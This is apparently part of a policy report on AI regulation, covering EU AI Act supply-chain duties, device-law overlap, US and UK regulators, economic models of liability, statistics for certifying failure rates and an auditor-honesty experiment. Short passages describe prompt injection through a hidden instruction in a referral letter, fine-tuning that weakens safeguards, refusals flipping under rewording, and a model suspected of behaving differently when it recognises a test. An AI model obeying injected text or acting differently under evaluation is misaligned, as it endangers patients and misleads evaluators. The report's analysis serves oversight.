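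Giving ordinary medical advice would make the chatbot high-risk only if the chatbot counted as a medical device requiring outside assessment. Device law also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose and excludes general-purpose software, even when people use it for health care. If the developer advertised the chatbot as a way to check symptoms, the disclaimer would probably fail. But the chatbot could answer thousands of questions a day about chest pain without becoming a device if the developer only invited people to "ask anything". In January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a service for discussing medical records and test results, and stated that it was not meant for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI did not initially offer the service in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

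The draft's presumption makes it harder for a provider to market a chatbot for hiring while disclaiming responsibility for that use. But a provider that accepted the high-risk label would have to show that one chatbot was accurate enough for hiring, exam grading, emergency triage and every other listed use the provider had not excluded. Most providers would probably write more careful exclusions instead, and some customers would ignore them.

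### When a customer becomes the provider

A customer that ignores an exclusion may take on the provider's duties. Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

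An employer that gives the chatbot a standing instruction to score every applicant has probably done the last of these. If so, it must manage the risks, test the system and write the technical documentation, under the supervision of a national authority. The AI Office continues to supervise the developer's own chatbot.

The developer must normally help such a customer. The European Parliament and Council require this help to include technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted technical access for testing. They also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But the duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

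A clear exclusion keeps the chatbot out of the high-risk tier and frees the developer from any duty to help customers who put it to a high-risk use anyway. This is fair to the developer, which should not have to support a use it has forbidden, but bad for the applicants, because the company now legally responsible for the scoring may be unable to examine the system that does it.

Other users also worry about who will be held responsible. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that sixteen arbitration institutions warned the Commission in July that its draft could impose duties on the wrong actors. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

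A different test applies to companies that modify the model itself. In guidelines it first published in July 2025, the Commission suggested treating a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, that would be 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small set of examples, usually takes far less, yet it can seriously weaken a model's safeguards. The maker of the CV tool could therefore fine-tune the model in a way that made it more willing to discuss pathogens, without becoming responsible for the laboratory claim under this test.

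### Following the safety evaluation to the hospital

The developer's full safety evaluation contains the pathogen study and many other tests. The one that matters to the hospital measures how often the model follows instructions hidden in a document it reads, a weakness known as prompt injection. A referral letter containing the hidden words "treat this patient as urgent" could move the patient up the queue.

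The evaluation, or parts of it, could reach the people responsible for the hospital's software in four steps.

1. **The AI Office.** The developer must keep its evaluation results ready for the Office, and if it has signed the Code of Practice's safety chapter, it sends a Model Report as well.
2. **The triage company.** Article 53 requires the developer to explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. The Act's list of minimum contents includes the model's tasks, its acceptable uses, its architecture and the origin of its training data, but not evaluation results. Article 25(4) may get the company further. It requires the developer and the triage company to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the company needs to comply with the Act. High-risk systems must resist manipulation, so the company has a good argument for seeing the prompt injection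 results. It has almost none for seeing the pathogen study.
3. **The notified body.** It can request more tests and, as a last resort, access to the trained model. But it makes these requests to the triage company, which probably uses the model over the internet and has no copy. The notified body may get no further than the company's contract with the developer.
4. **The national device authority.** If it cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the triage assistant complies.

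The hospital's regulator can therefore see some of the evaluation, indirectly and probably only after a problem has arisen. It can consider the results, but the Act does not let it presume that the triage assistant is safe because the AI Office has received a report on the model. The regulator does not have to repeat the pathogen study, which is irrelevant to triage. The triage company still has to test the finished assistant on triage.

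This division of work suits the pathogen study but works less well for prompt injection. The developer, the triage company and the CV company may all test for the same weakness, and their supervisors may never compare the results. The European Parliament and Council also decided that information the AI Office collects while supervising systems may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. A device authority that learned of a fault this way could act under the AI Act, but it would probably need to gather its own evidence for a case under device law.

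For the CV tool, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority for any documentation it needs to do its job, and the authority must obtain it from the provider if necessary. This gives a specialist in discrimination a way to see the tool's test results. But those results are for the tool, so the equality body would still depend on others for information about the model.

Updates are also a problem, because a triage test from January may no longer be valid if the developer replaces the model in March. The triage company needs a contract that requires the developer to keep the tested version available and to warn the company before retiring it. Otherwise the developer could change a medical product without the device authority or the hospital knowing.

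### Overlap between the AI Act and product law

The triage assistant must satisfy both device law and the AI Act because medical devices are in Section A of Annex I. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives toys and radio equipment as other examples of Section A products. It lists motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail in Section B, where the EU relies on sector law to incorporate the AI requirements.

Under Section A, one notified body can assess both sets of requirements if it has enough expertise in both. The Omnibus therefore introduced codes for the products and technologies that a notified body is competent to assess. To assess the triage assistant, a body would need one code for medical devices and another for generative AI. Bodies that already assess medical devices can start assessing AI before they have a separate designation under the AI Act, but they must apply for one by January 2028.

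#### Machinery's move to Section B

Some warehouse robots use a camera to detect people and stop before hitting them. Under Section A, their manufacturers would have had to comply directly with the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as with the Machinery Regulation. Now the Commission must write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's duties for Section A products start on the same date, so the move causes no extra delay if the Commission finishes on time. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

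*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that the aim is to reorganise the duties without eliminating them. It adds that the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

#### The power to limit AI Act duties

For products that stay in Section A, the Omnibus gave the Commission a narrower power. The Commission can limit specific AI Act duties if the sector's law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, and if the overall level of protection does not fall. It must adopt the rules setting these limits by 2 August 2027, naming the systems and duties concerned, and Parliament or the Council can block them.

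For the triage assistant, risk management is an obvious candidate for a limit, because device law has long required it. The Commission would probably have trouble justifying a limit on the AI Act's rules on checking training data for bias, since device law has no close equivalent. It is also unclear how much a limit would help the triage company. The Commission's power to set limits covers systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to, but the assistant is also high-risk because of its use.

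#### Retreat or tidying up

These changes can be read as the EU retreating from a single set of rules. Each sector can now develop its own version of the AI requirements, and these versions may diverge. The Commission also decides what counts as equivalent, perhaps under pressure from industries that want fewer duties. In December 2025 it proposed moving medical devices to Section B too, although the Omnibus left them in Section A.

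The EU may instead be removing duplicate work. A robot manufacturer gains little by proving the same thing twice, and a machinery inspector probably understands crushing hazards better than a general AI authority does. The European Parliament and Council require the new machinery rules to reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and to ensure a consistent level of protection.

For the core safety requirements, the text fits the second reading better, but the supply chain is a strong argument for the first. The Commission must carry over into machinery law the provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but not Article 25. A robot manufacturer that builds on a general-purpose model could therefore lose its claim to a written agreement with the model's developer and have only the basic information that Article 53 guarantees. The Commission may also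 limit Article 25 duties for Section A products. Device law requires manufacturers to control their suppliers, but it does not bind the suppliers directly. If the Commission accepted that as equivalent, the triage company would still be responsible for the model in its product but would have less power to get information about it.

### The same products in the US and the UK

American and British regulators start with the product or the harm, so they do not have to place all four items in one scheme.

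| | US authority and rule | UK authority and rule | What no national authority has to check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The federal testing centre, with the developer's consent; state frontier laws | AISI, with the developer's consent | The laboratory claim |
| Triage assistant | FDA, under device law, unless an exemption applies | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | The model, beyond its effect on triage |
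| CV tool | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the courts, under civil rights law | Equality and Human Rights Commission and tribunals, under the Equality Act 2010; Information Commissioner, under data protection law | Whether the tool is accurate or fair |
| Chatbot | Federal Trade Commission, under the ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Information Commissioner; Competition and Markets Authority, under consumer law; Ofcom, for some functions | The quality of its medical advice, unless it is a device |

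Congress also limited the FDA's authority over software like the triage assistant. In 2016 it exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on the software. A triage company might claim this exemption by showing nurses the reasons for each ranking. However, a language model's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and a nurse with forty people waiting has little time to check.

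If the FDA does review the assistant, the developer can send its safety evaluation to the agency in a "master file", which lets a device maker refer to a supplier's confidential information without seeing it. FDA reviewers could then read the prompt injection results when they assess the assistant. This protects the developer's trade secrets, but the developer has to agree, and reviewers would use only what bears on triage. In the UK, AISI may already have tested the model for the same weakness, but no statute requires AISI to give unpublished results to the MHRA.

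Most checks on the CV tool happen after someone complains. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, pursue a claim that the software company Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its screening tools. Such a lawsuit can force a company to disclose evidence that applicants would never otherwise see. Federal enforcement is less likely to do so, because in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results without proof of intent. Biased CV tools usually lead to this kind of case.

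#### How the regulators coordinate

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the data protection, competition, communications and financial regulators. In 2024 it opened a pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, where a company could put one question to several of these regulators and get a joint answer. The advice was informal, and the service did not test models. The MHRA and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, two of the most important regulators for the triage assistant and the CV tool, do not belong to the forum and coordinate through other channels.

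In the US, the EEOC, the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said jointly in 2023 that existing law applies to automated systems. The statement clarified their position but did not create a shared file of evidence about any model. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and other agencies to test models for national security risks. The taskforce was better suited to the laboratory claim than to hospital triage.

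Regulators have sometimes found it easier to coordinate across borders within one sector than across sectors. The FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada were able to publish joint principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021 because all three deal with similar products and manufacturers. A device reviewer and an employment lawyer have less in common, even if the products they examine run on the same model.

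### General methods with sector thresholds

One proposal for reducing this duplication is to standardise test methods across all sectors and let each sector decide what counts as a pass. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that general standards cannot set useful performance thresholds, because an error rate that is acceptable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medicine. They want general standards to define families of tests and the form of the evidence. Sector "profiles" would then add metrics, operating conditions and pass marks.

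Clinical triage is one example. The general standard might define how to measure sensitivity (the share of urgent cases a system catches) and specificity (the share of non-urgent cases it does not flag as urgent). The clinical profile would set minimum values for both and specify how common urgent cases should be among the test patients. It would also require the system's confidence to match its accuracy across demographic groups.

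The proportion of urgent cases strongly affects how many of an assistant's alarms are correct. Suppose an assistant with 96% sensitivity and 90% specificity assesses 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals. If 50 patients at the first hospital are urgent, it catches 48 and raises 95 false alarms, so only about one alarm in three is correct. If 200 at the second are urgent, it catches 192 and raises 80 false alarms, so about seven alarms in ten are correct. Nurses at the first hospital may learn to ignore the assistant, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same at both. A specialist in emergency medicine should choose the test conditions, including the proportion of urgent cases, while a general standards committee can define the calculation.

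The proposal would also make the developer's evaluation easier to reuse. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that each provider supply a ready-made environment where outsiders can rerun the tests, and a statement of which functions the provider has and has not tested. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so Bisconti and Galisai define a reproducible result as one that stays stable under controlled variation, even if the wording changes. The triage and CV companies could then start from the same prompt injection results and add only the tests their own products need.

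The European Parliament and Council have taken a step in this direction by telling the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. They set no deadline beyond "without undue delay", and the general AI standards on which the new ones would build are late. The proposal itself is untested, and it acknowledges that methods for evaluating AI are immature. It also warns that a sector authority and a digital authority might each assume the other was checking something. A written list of who checks what would help, and would cost far less than new standards.

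For products, this seems the most promising way to combine the two designs. It works less well for the laboratory claim, which has no sector regulator to write a profile. The obvious remedy is to treat dangerous capabilities as a separate field. Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists would write the profile, and a public body would approve the threshold. Device authorities could then leave dangerous capabilities to that body and concentrate on whether the triage assistant ranks patients correctly.

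## Theory: what models of regulation predict

A government that set a threshold for dangerous capabilities would still have to decide when to enforce it and against whom. Economists studied both decisions long before frontier AI existed, mostly with simple mathematical models of how companies respond to rules. These models help identify which facts would have to be true for a regulatory design to succeed, but they cannot establish how AI developers behave.

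### Rules before harm or payment after it

The usual alternative to safety regulation is liability, a duty to pay for harm after causing it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide which works better:

- **Knowledge.** Liability leaves precautions to the company, which is an advantage if the company understands the risk better than the government does.
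- **Ability to pay.** A company has too little reason to be careful if it could cause more harm than it can pay for.
- **Escaping suit.** The same is true if victims may never find out who harmed them.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts act only after an accident, while regulators also spend time on companies that would never have had one.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, formally modelled the first three. A company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm h, the socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)h. But the company pays for the harm only if it is sued, which happens with probability q, and it can never pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

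Suppose a developer with assets of €50 billion could contribute to a pandemic that does €500 billion of damage, and victims have a 50% chance of holding it liable. The developer will take as much care as if the damage were €25 billion, a twentieth of the actual damage. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that courts can correct for a low chance of suit by multiplying damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that the injurer is held liable. Here that would double the award to €1 trillion, but the developer could still pay only €50 billion, so it would take no more care.

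The regulator in the 1983 model cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it gives all of them the standard that suits the average one. As a result, the safest companies take too much care and the most dangerous take too little. Regulation still works better than liability if q or y is low enough, or if the companies are similar enough. Liability adds nothing to regulation if it is too weak to make any company exceed the minimum standard. But often the best policy is to use both, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because liability leads the riskier companies to exceed it.

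Frontier models have two of the features that favour early rules. The worst harms could exceed any developer's assets, and investigators might never learn which chatbot had helped someone grow a pathogen. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence from environmental law that companies take less care when they cannot pay for the damage they cause. It adds that insurance would have to be compulsory, since a company gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never have to pay. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that AI's possible harms are also too hard to predict for liability to make developers take full account of them.

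*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) finds that developers have much better access to information and expertise than regulators, and that some of what they know would be difficult to pass on even if the law required it. So although the theory supports rules before release, the government has to write them while knowing less than the companies they apply to. Auditing matters partly because it can narrow that gap in knowledge.

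The maker of the CV-screening tool, by contrast, can probably afford to compensate the people the tool wrongly rejects, but few of them will ever know that software marked them down. Higher damages could work here, and so could a duty to disclose test results, which would make lawsuits more likely.

### Prescribing a technology, a result or a process

A legislature that chooses early rules must also decide what the rules prescribe. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three types of rule in *Management-Based Regulation*. A technology-based rule tells companies what equipment or steps to use. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets companies choose how to reach it. A management-based rule makes companies analyse their own hazards, write procedures to control them and follow those procedures.

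For the laboratory claim, a technology-based rule might require a particular filter on questions about pathogens. A performance-based rule might require that novices with the model do no better than novices with a search engine. California's SB 53 is management-based because it requires developers to write and follow their own frameworks.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based rules can work well when companies differ from one another and regulators have trouble monitoring results. Meat inspection is one of their cases. American inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat plants to list the hazards at every stage of processing and identify the points where they could control them. Plants must set their own limit for each point, monitor it and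 record what they do when something exceeds the limit. They don't need approval for the plan, but inspectors can read the records and take samples.

Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about monitoring. It is less certain to meet the condition about differences, because only a handful of companies build these models and their methods are fairly similar. Those methods change quickly, though, so a rule that prescribed one filter could soon be out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) favours making developers identify adequate safety practices because regulators know less than developers, a reason much like Shavell's first factor. It says that specific rules might be preferable if adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can turn them into requirements.

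The meat example also shows a weakness in the frontier laws. A plant that ships contaminated meat has broken the rules even if its paperwork was good. An auditor of a frontier framework has no equally reliable test of the result, so the auditor has to judge the plan itself, and Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as "good management".

### How a weak downstream standard can reduce safety

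Sector regulators usually apply their standards to the company that makes the finished product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine what this does to the company that supplied the model. Their game has a regulator, a "generalist" that builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" that adapts it for one field. They move in this order:

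1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the model up to some level of safety, or withdraws.
4. The specialist adds more safety, or withdraws. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.
5. The product goes on sale, and the companies share the revenue.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level, and each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds. Suppose that one unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue and that the companies split it equally. (Laufer and colleagues let them bargain over the split, but a fixed one keeps the arithmetic short.)

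Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, the point at which a little more safety would cost it as much as its half of the extra revenue, and the product reaches 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the product already reaches. The generalist can now add nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. The specialist adds all 0.49 itself and barely breaks even, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule. The generalist comes out ahead because it loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs.

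| Minimum standard | Generalist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Generalist 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe than no standard would. The loss is largest near the bottom of that range, where safety falls by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share, some weak standard will make the product less safe. The range of harmful standards widens as the generalist's share grows.

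A strong standard on the specialist alone raises safety, but the generalist takes all the profit. With standards on both, the product is just as safe and each company earns more than it would without regulation. The companies could not reach this outcome by agreement alone, because once the generalist had done its part, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it promised. This may help explain why some developers ask for regulation.

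#### The assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption is that the specialist can replace whatever safety the generalist leaves out. This is partly true of prompt injection, because a developer can train its model to ignore instructions hidden in documents, and a triage company can also screen referral letters before the model reads them. If a device regulator set a modest standard for the finished assistant, the developer might leave more of the work to the triage company. The assumption fails for the laboratory claim, because the triage company cannot remove knowledge of pathogens from a model that other customers also use.

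The effect also depends on customers paying more for safer products. Otherwise, neither company in the simple game would invest in safety without regulation, and a weak standard would have no investment to reduce. The generalist also has to move first and correctly predict the specialist's response. The exact shape of the cost curve matters less. Laufer and colleagues expect the proof to extend to steeper curves, and they find the same effect in simulations where companies invest in performance as well as safety.

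The game has no auditor. It assumes that the regulator sees the true level of safety and that penalties are strict enough that nobody breaks the rules. Relaxing these assumptions could make the result worse. Suppose the generalist trusted the 0.49 standard and added nothing, but the specialist could fake compliance. The specialist would then add only the 0.25 that was in its own interest, and the product would be half as safe as it was without regulation.

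The model is a good reason to distrust weak standards that apply only to downstream companies, and it somewhat supports the EU's choice to put duties on both AI models and AI systems. It is not evidence that any real standard has backfired. Nobody has measured where the device regulators' requirements fall on the model's scale, and a strict requirement could well be above the harmful range.

### How likely detection must be

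A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least what the company saves by breaking the rule. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could save €60 million by skipping an evaluation. The EU's maximum fine for breaking its rules on AI models is 3% of turnover, or €600 million here. Skipping the evaluation stops being worthwhile when the chance of paying that fine reaches 60/600, or 10%.

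An auditor with partial access might achieve that, but two of the calculation's assumptions favor the regulator. The first is that the Commission would impose the maximum fine. If it usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the developer would face a fine of €60 million, and detection would have to be certain to deter it. The second is that the developer would save only the cost of the evaluation by skipping it, when it might also launch a month before a rival. If that month were worth €1 billion, even certain detection and the full fine would not deter the developer. Illinois's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would be far too low in either case.

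Other consequences can make up some of the difference. The Commission can take a model off the market, customers may leave, and a manager who lies to officials may fear for their own career. Detection also requires proof that will stand up in court, which is harder to get than a suspicion. A higher fine can compensate for weak auditing only until it reaches the legal cap or exceeds what the company can pay.

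### How many tests a safety claim needs

The probability of detecting a false claim depends partly on how much testing the auditor does. Suppose a developer claims that its filter fails on fewer than one pathogen question in 10,000. An auditor asks n questions and the filter blocks them all. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. To support the claim with confidence 1 − α, the auditor needs that chance to be no more than α, which gives

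n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95% confidence that a filter's failure rate is below 0.0001, an auditor needs to test 29,956 questions, or about 30,000, without a failure. This number is roughly three divided by the failure rate. If the filter fails once, the auditor needs about 47,000 questions to support the same claim.

An automated test can easily ask 30,000 questions, but the formula holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the auditor wrote 300 questions and had a computer reword each of them 100 times. If rewording never changed the outcome, the auditor would really have run 300 trials, enough to support a failure rate of about one in 100. In practice, rewording can change the outcome. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after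 minor changes in syntax. A test that uses only one wording of each question could therefore miss many failures.

The trials must also represent what users will ask, which is harder to arrange. A malicious user searches for a question that works rather than picking one at random, and may then share it, after which the failure rate on that question is close to 100%. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, as AISI suspected when it examined Astra. The result applies only to the version the auditor tested.

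The formula is even harder to apply to the laboratory claim itself, because whether a model gives material help depends on how well people carry out a procedure with it, and no developer will recruit 30,000 novices to test that. A claim about a filter is much easier to support statistically than a claim about what people can do once they get past it.

### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl propose basing certification on this kind of statistics. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then tests whether the system stays below that rate, using methods called RoMA and gRoMA.

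RoMA takes one input and makes many slightly altered copies, such as a photograph of a pedestrian with different amounts of glare. For each copy, it records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if they do not, tries to transform them so that they do. If the original or transformed scores fit, it uses the curve to estimate how often the system's confidence in a wrong answer would be high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

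Rare failures take many tests to count, so estimating their rate from the distribution of a model's confidence scores could save a great deal of testing. On small aviation networks of 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. Anyone with the published settings can also rerun the test and show when a certificate is wrong. An auditor needs the confidence scores, which developers do not always provide, but not the model's weights.

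The proposal's main contribution is its first stage, in which a public body would set a numerical limit on acceptable risk before the test. The EU leaves the provider to judge which remaining risks are acceptable. Setting the limit in advance would answer the second of the four questions, about the criterion, and leave the developer less room to adjust its standard to its results.

The second stage is not ready for frontier models. Levy and Perl admit that when researchers introduce typing errors, the scores of large language models often fail the test for a normal distribution, which voids the formal guarantee. In one such experiment, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. That error is small for a failure rate of about 6%, but too large for establishing a rate of one in 10,000. The method also excludes deliberate attacks, unfairness, and any input outside the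 agreed range, so it would leave out most of what worries people about pathogens.

Their own example shows how much testing a low failure rate requires. They imagine certifying a hypothetical automatic braking system to the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours. They say that Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary sample size, but they do not calculate it. If the target is treated as one failure in a billion trials, with 99% confidence, the inequality requires at least 2.3 × 10^18 sampled images. A computer that tested a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. Simply counting failures would take 4.6 billion trials, provided none were found.

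### Whether the EU's tiers are based on risk

Levy and Perl draw on the legal scholar Martin Ebers, whose article *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that important parts of the AI Act do not follow the risk-based approach it claims to take. In their summary, Ebers objects that the Act's categories are predefined and inflexible, that providers largely certify themselves, and that the Act relies on little empirical evidence and does not weigh a system's benefits against its risks.

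Much of this is accurate as a description. A tool that screens CVs for two posts at a small company is in the same tier as one that screens a million applicants. A harmful use that Annex III does not list stays outside the high-risk tier until the law changes, however much evidence of harm there is.

But a fixed list is easier to audit, because an outsider can usually tell quickly whether a product screens CVs. If the tier depended on a calculation of expected harm, the provider would supply most of the numbers, and an authority would have to dispute them one by one. Fry finds no agreed definition of "risk-based" among scholars or officials, and notes that European countries measure risk quite differently even under the same food safety rules. Tailoring the tiers more closely to risk could therefore make them harder to check and less consistent between countries.

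This answers the complaint about inflexible categories better than the complaint about self-certification. A legislature could keep the list and still send inspectors to check the products on it. The exemptions in Article 6(3) also give up some of the list's advantage, because they let the provider make the kind of judgment that a fixed category avoids. Ebers thinks the EU can repair the Act in how it implements it, and better evidence for adding and removing uses would be a sensible place to start.

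### Approval before release

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell consider a stricter design, approval regulation, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under this design, a company must run experiments on its product, and the government bases its licensing decision partly on the results. Carpenter and Ezell warn that simply copying drug approval would fit frontier AI poorly.

- It is hard to define the product, because a developer can change a model's instructions, tools and filters every week.
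- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms.
- Risks may spread from one system or user to others, while a drug mostly endangers the patient who takes it.
- Developers, cloud companies and customers all influence what the finished system does, so it's unclear who should apply for the licence.

The last two problems are the hardest to solve. A regulator could license a model and learn later that a customer had connected it to laboratory equipment.

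Supporters can reply that good tests sometimes follow the requirement to have them. Well-controlled trials became a normal part of American drug development largely after Congress demanded evidence of effectiveness in 1962. A developer that cannot release a model without convincing evidence has a strong reason to invent better evaluations, which a developer asked only for documents lacks. The regulator would not have to know in advance which test is best. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests letting developers make their own argument in a safety case, a structured explanation, backed by evidence, of why a system is safe enough for a particular setting. It predicts that regulators would review these cases fairly promptly and thoroughly because few companies build frontier models.

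Carpenter and Ezell think that better evaluations and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties. For now, approval looks more workable for a narrow claim with a public threshold, such as the laboratory claim, than for a general finding that a model is safe. A regulator that had to make the general finding might reject every model, or approve models on evidence that could not support the finding.

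### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan instead defend regulating the company that builds frontier models, largely regardless of what those models are. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

Spending is easier to define than training compute. A definition of training compute has to specify whether to count work repeated after a run fails and restarts from a saved point, and whether to count the computing power an older model used to write training data for the new one. Legislators could settle both points, but their answers might differ between states, and developers would have an incentive to stay just below the threshold.

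They also point to dangers that testing one model cannot reveal. A thief might steal the method for training a powerful system. Or one model might have dangerous biological knowledge but be too weak to use it, while a second, more capable model lacks that knowledge. Each would look fairly safe until someone connected them.

Regulating uses of AI risks reaching too far. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs. They argue that it could have covered a small business that posted a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the post. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also observes that many use-based laws in practice impose obligations before any harm occurs. A government that regulates uses to spare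 AI developers this burden may shift it to their customers.

A spending trigger will miss some dangerous developers. A company could spend $200 million copying a rival's methods and reach similar capabilities a year later. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that they want to reduce the role of model-based and use-based rules without abolishing them, and that legislators could change the spending threshold or add a second trigger. An outsider can also check a company's spending, since financial auditors already examine its accounts.

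Rules about a whole company tend to be management-based, so an audit under them might never test whether the model helps novices with pathogens. But an auditor with authority over a single model has no reason to look for a second, more helpful one. To check the laboratory claim properly, an auditor would need enough access to the company to find out which models exist, and a good test to run on each.

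## Experiments: how auditors and evaluation methods perform under test

Even an auditor with full access and a good test may report what the client wants to hear. In a study of polluting factories in India, economists measured how often this happens and tested whether a different way of hiring auditors prevents it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. On paper, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

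Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which for most of them was less than a proper audit would cost.
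3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

Near the end, the colleges also checked plants under the old system and found that auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

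The four changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

Average pollution from plants in the new arrangement also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and when Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the fall was between 0.11 and 0.14. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from a truthful report. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Without this enforcement, honest reports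 might have had much less effect.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

### A market with few developers and few auditors

Gujarat's old system resembles most US AI audit laws and bills because the audited company picks and pays the auditor. Certification and the threat of losing it did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, which is a reason to doubt that statutory independence rules will be enough for AI. The effect may not be the same size for AI, because some of the Indian auditors sold reports for $200 to $300 and apparently skipped measurements, while a well-known AI evaluator has a public reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

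The central pool would be the easiest part to copy, since a public body could charge each frontier developer a fee and pay the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, but only a few organisations can test frontier AI for biological dangers. If three could do the work and one already advised the developer, only two would be left to choose from at random. The developer could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unfavourable report, which is much of the benefit, but the auditor and developer would probably expect to work together again soon.

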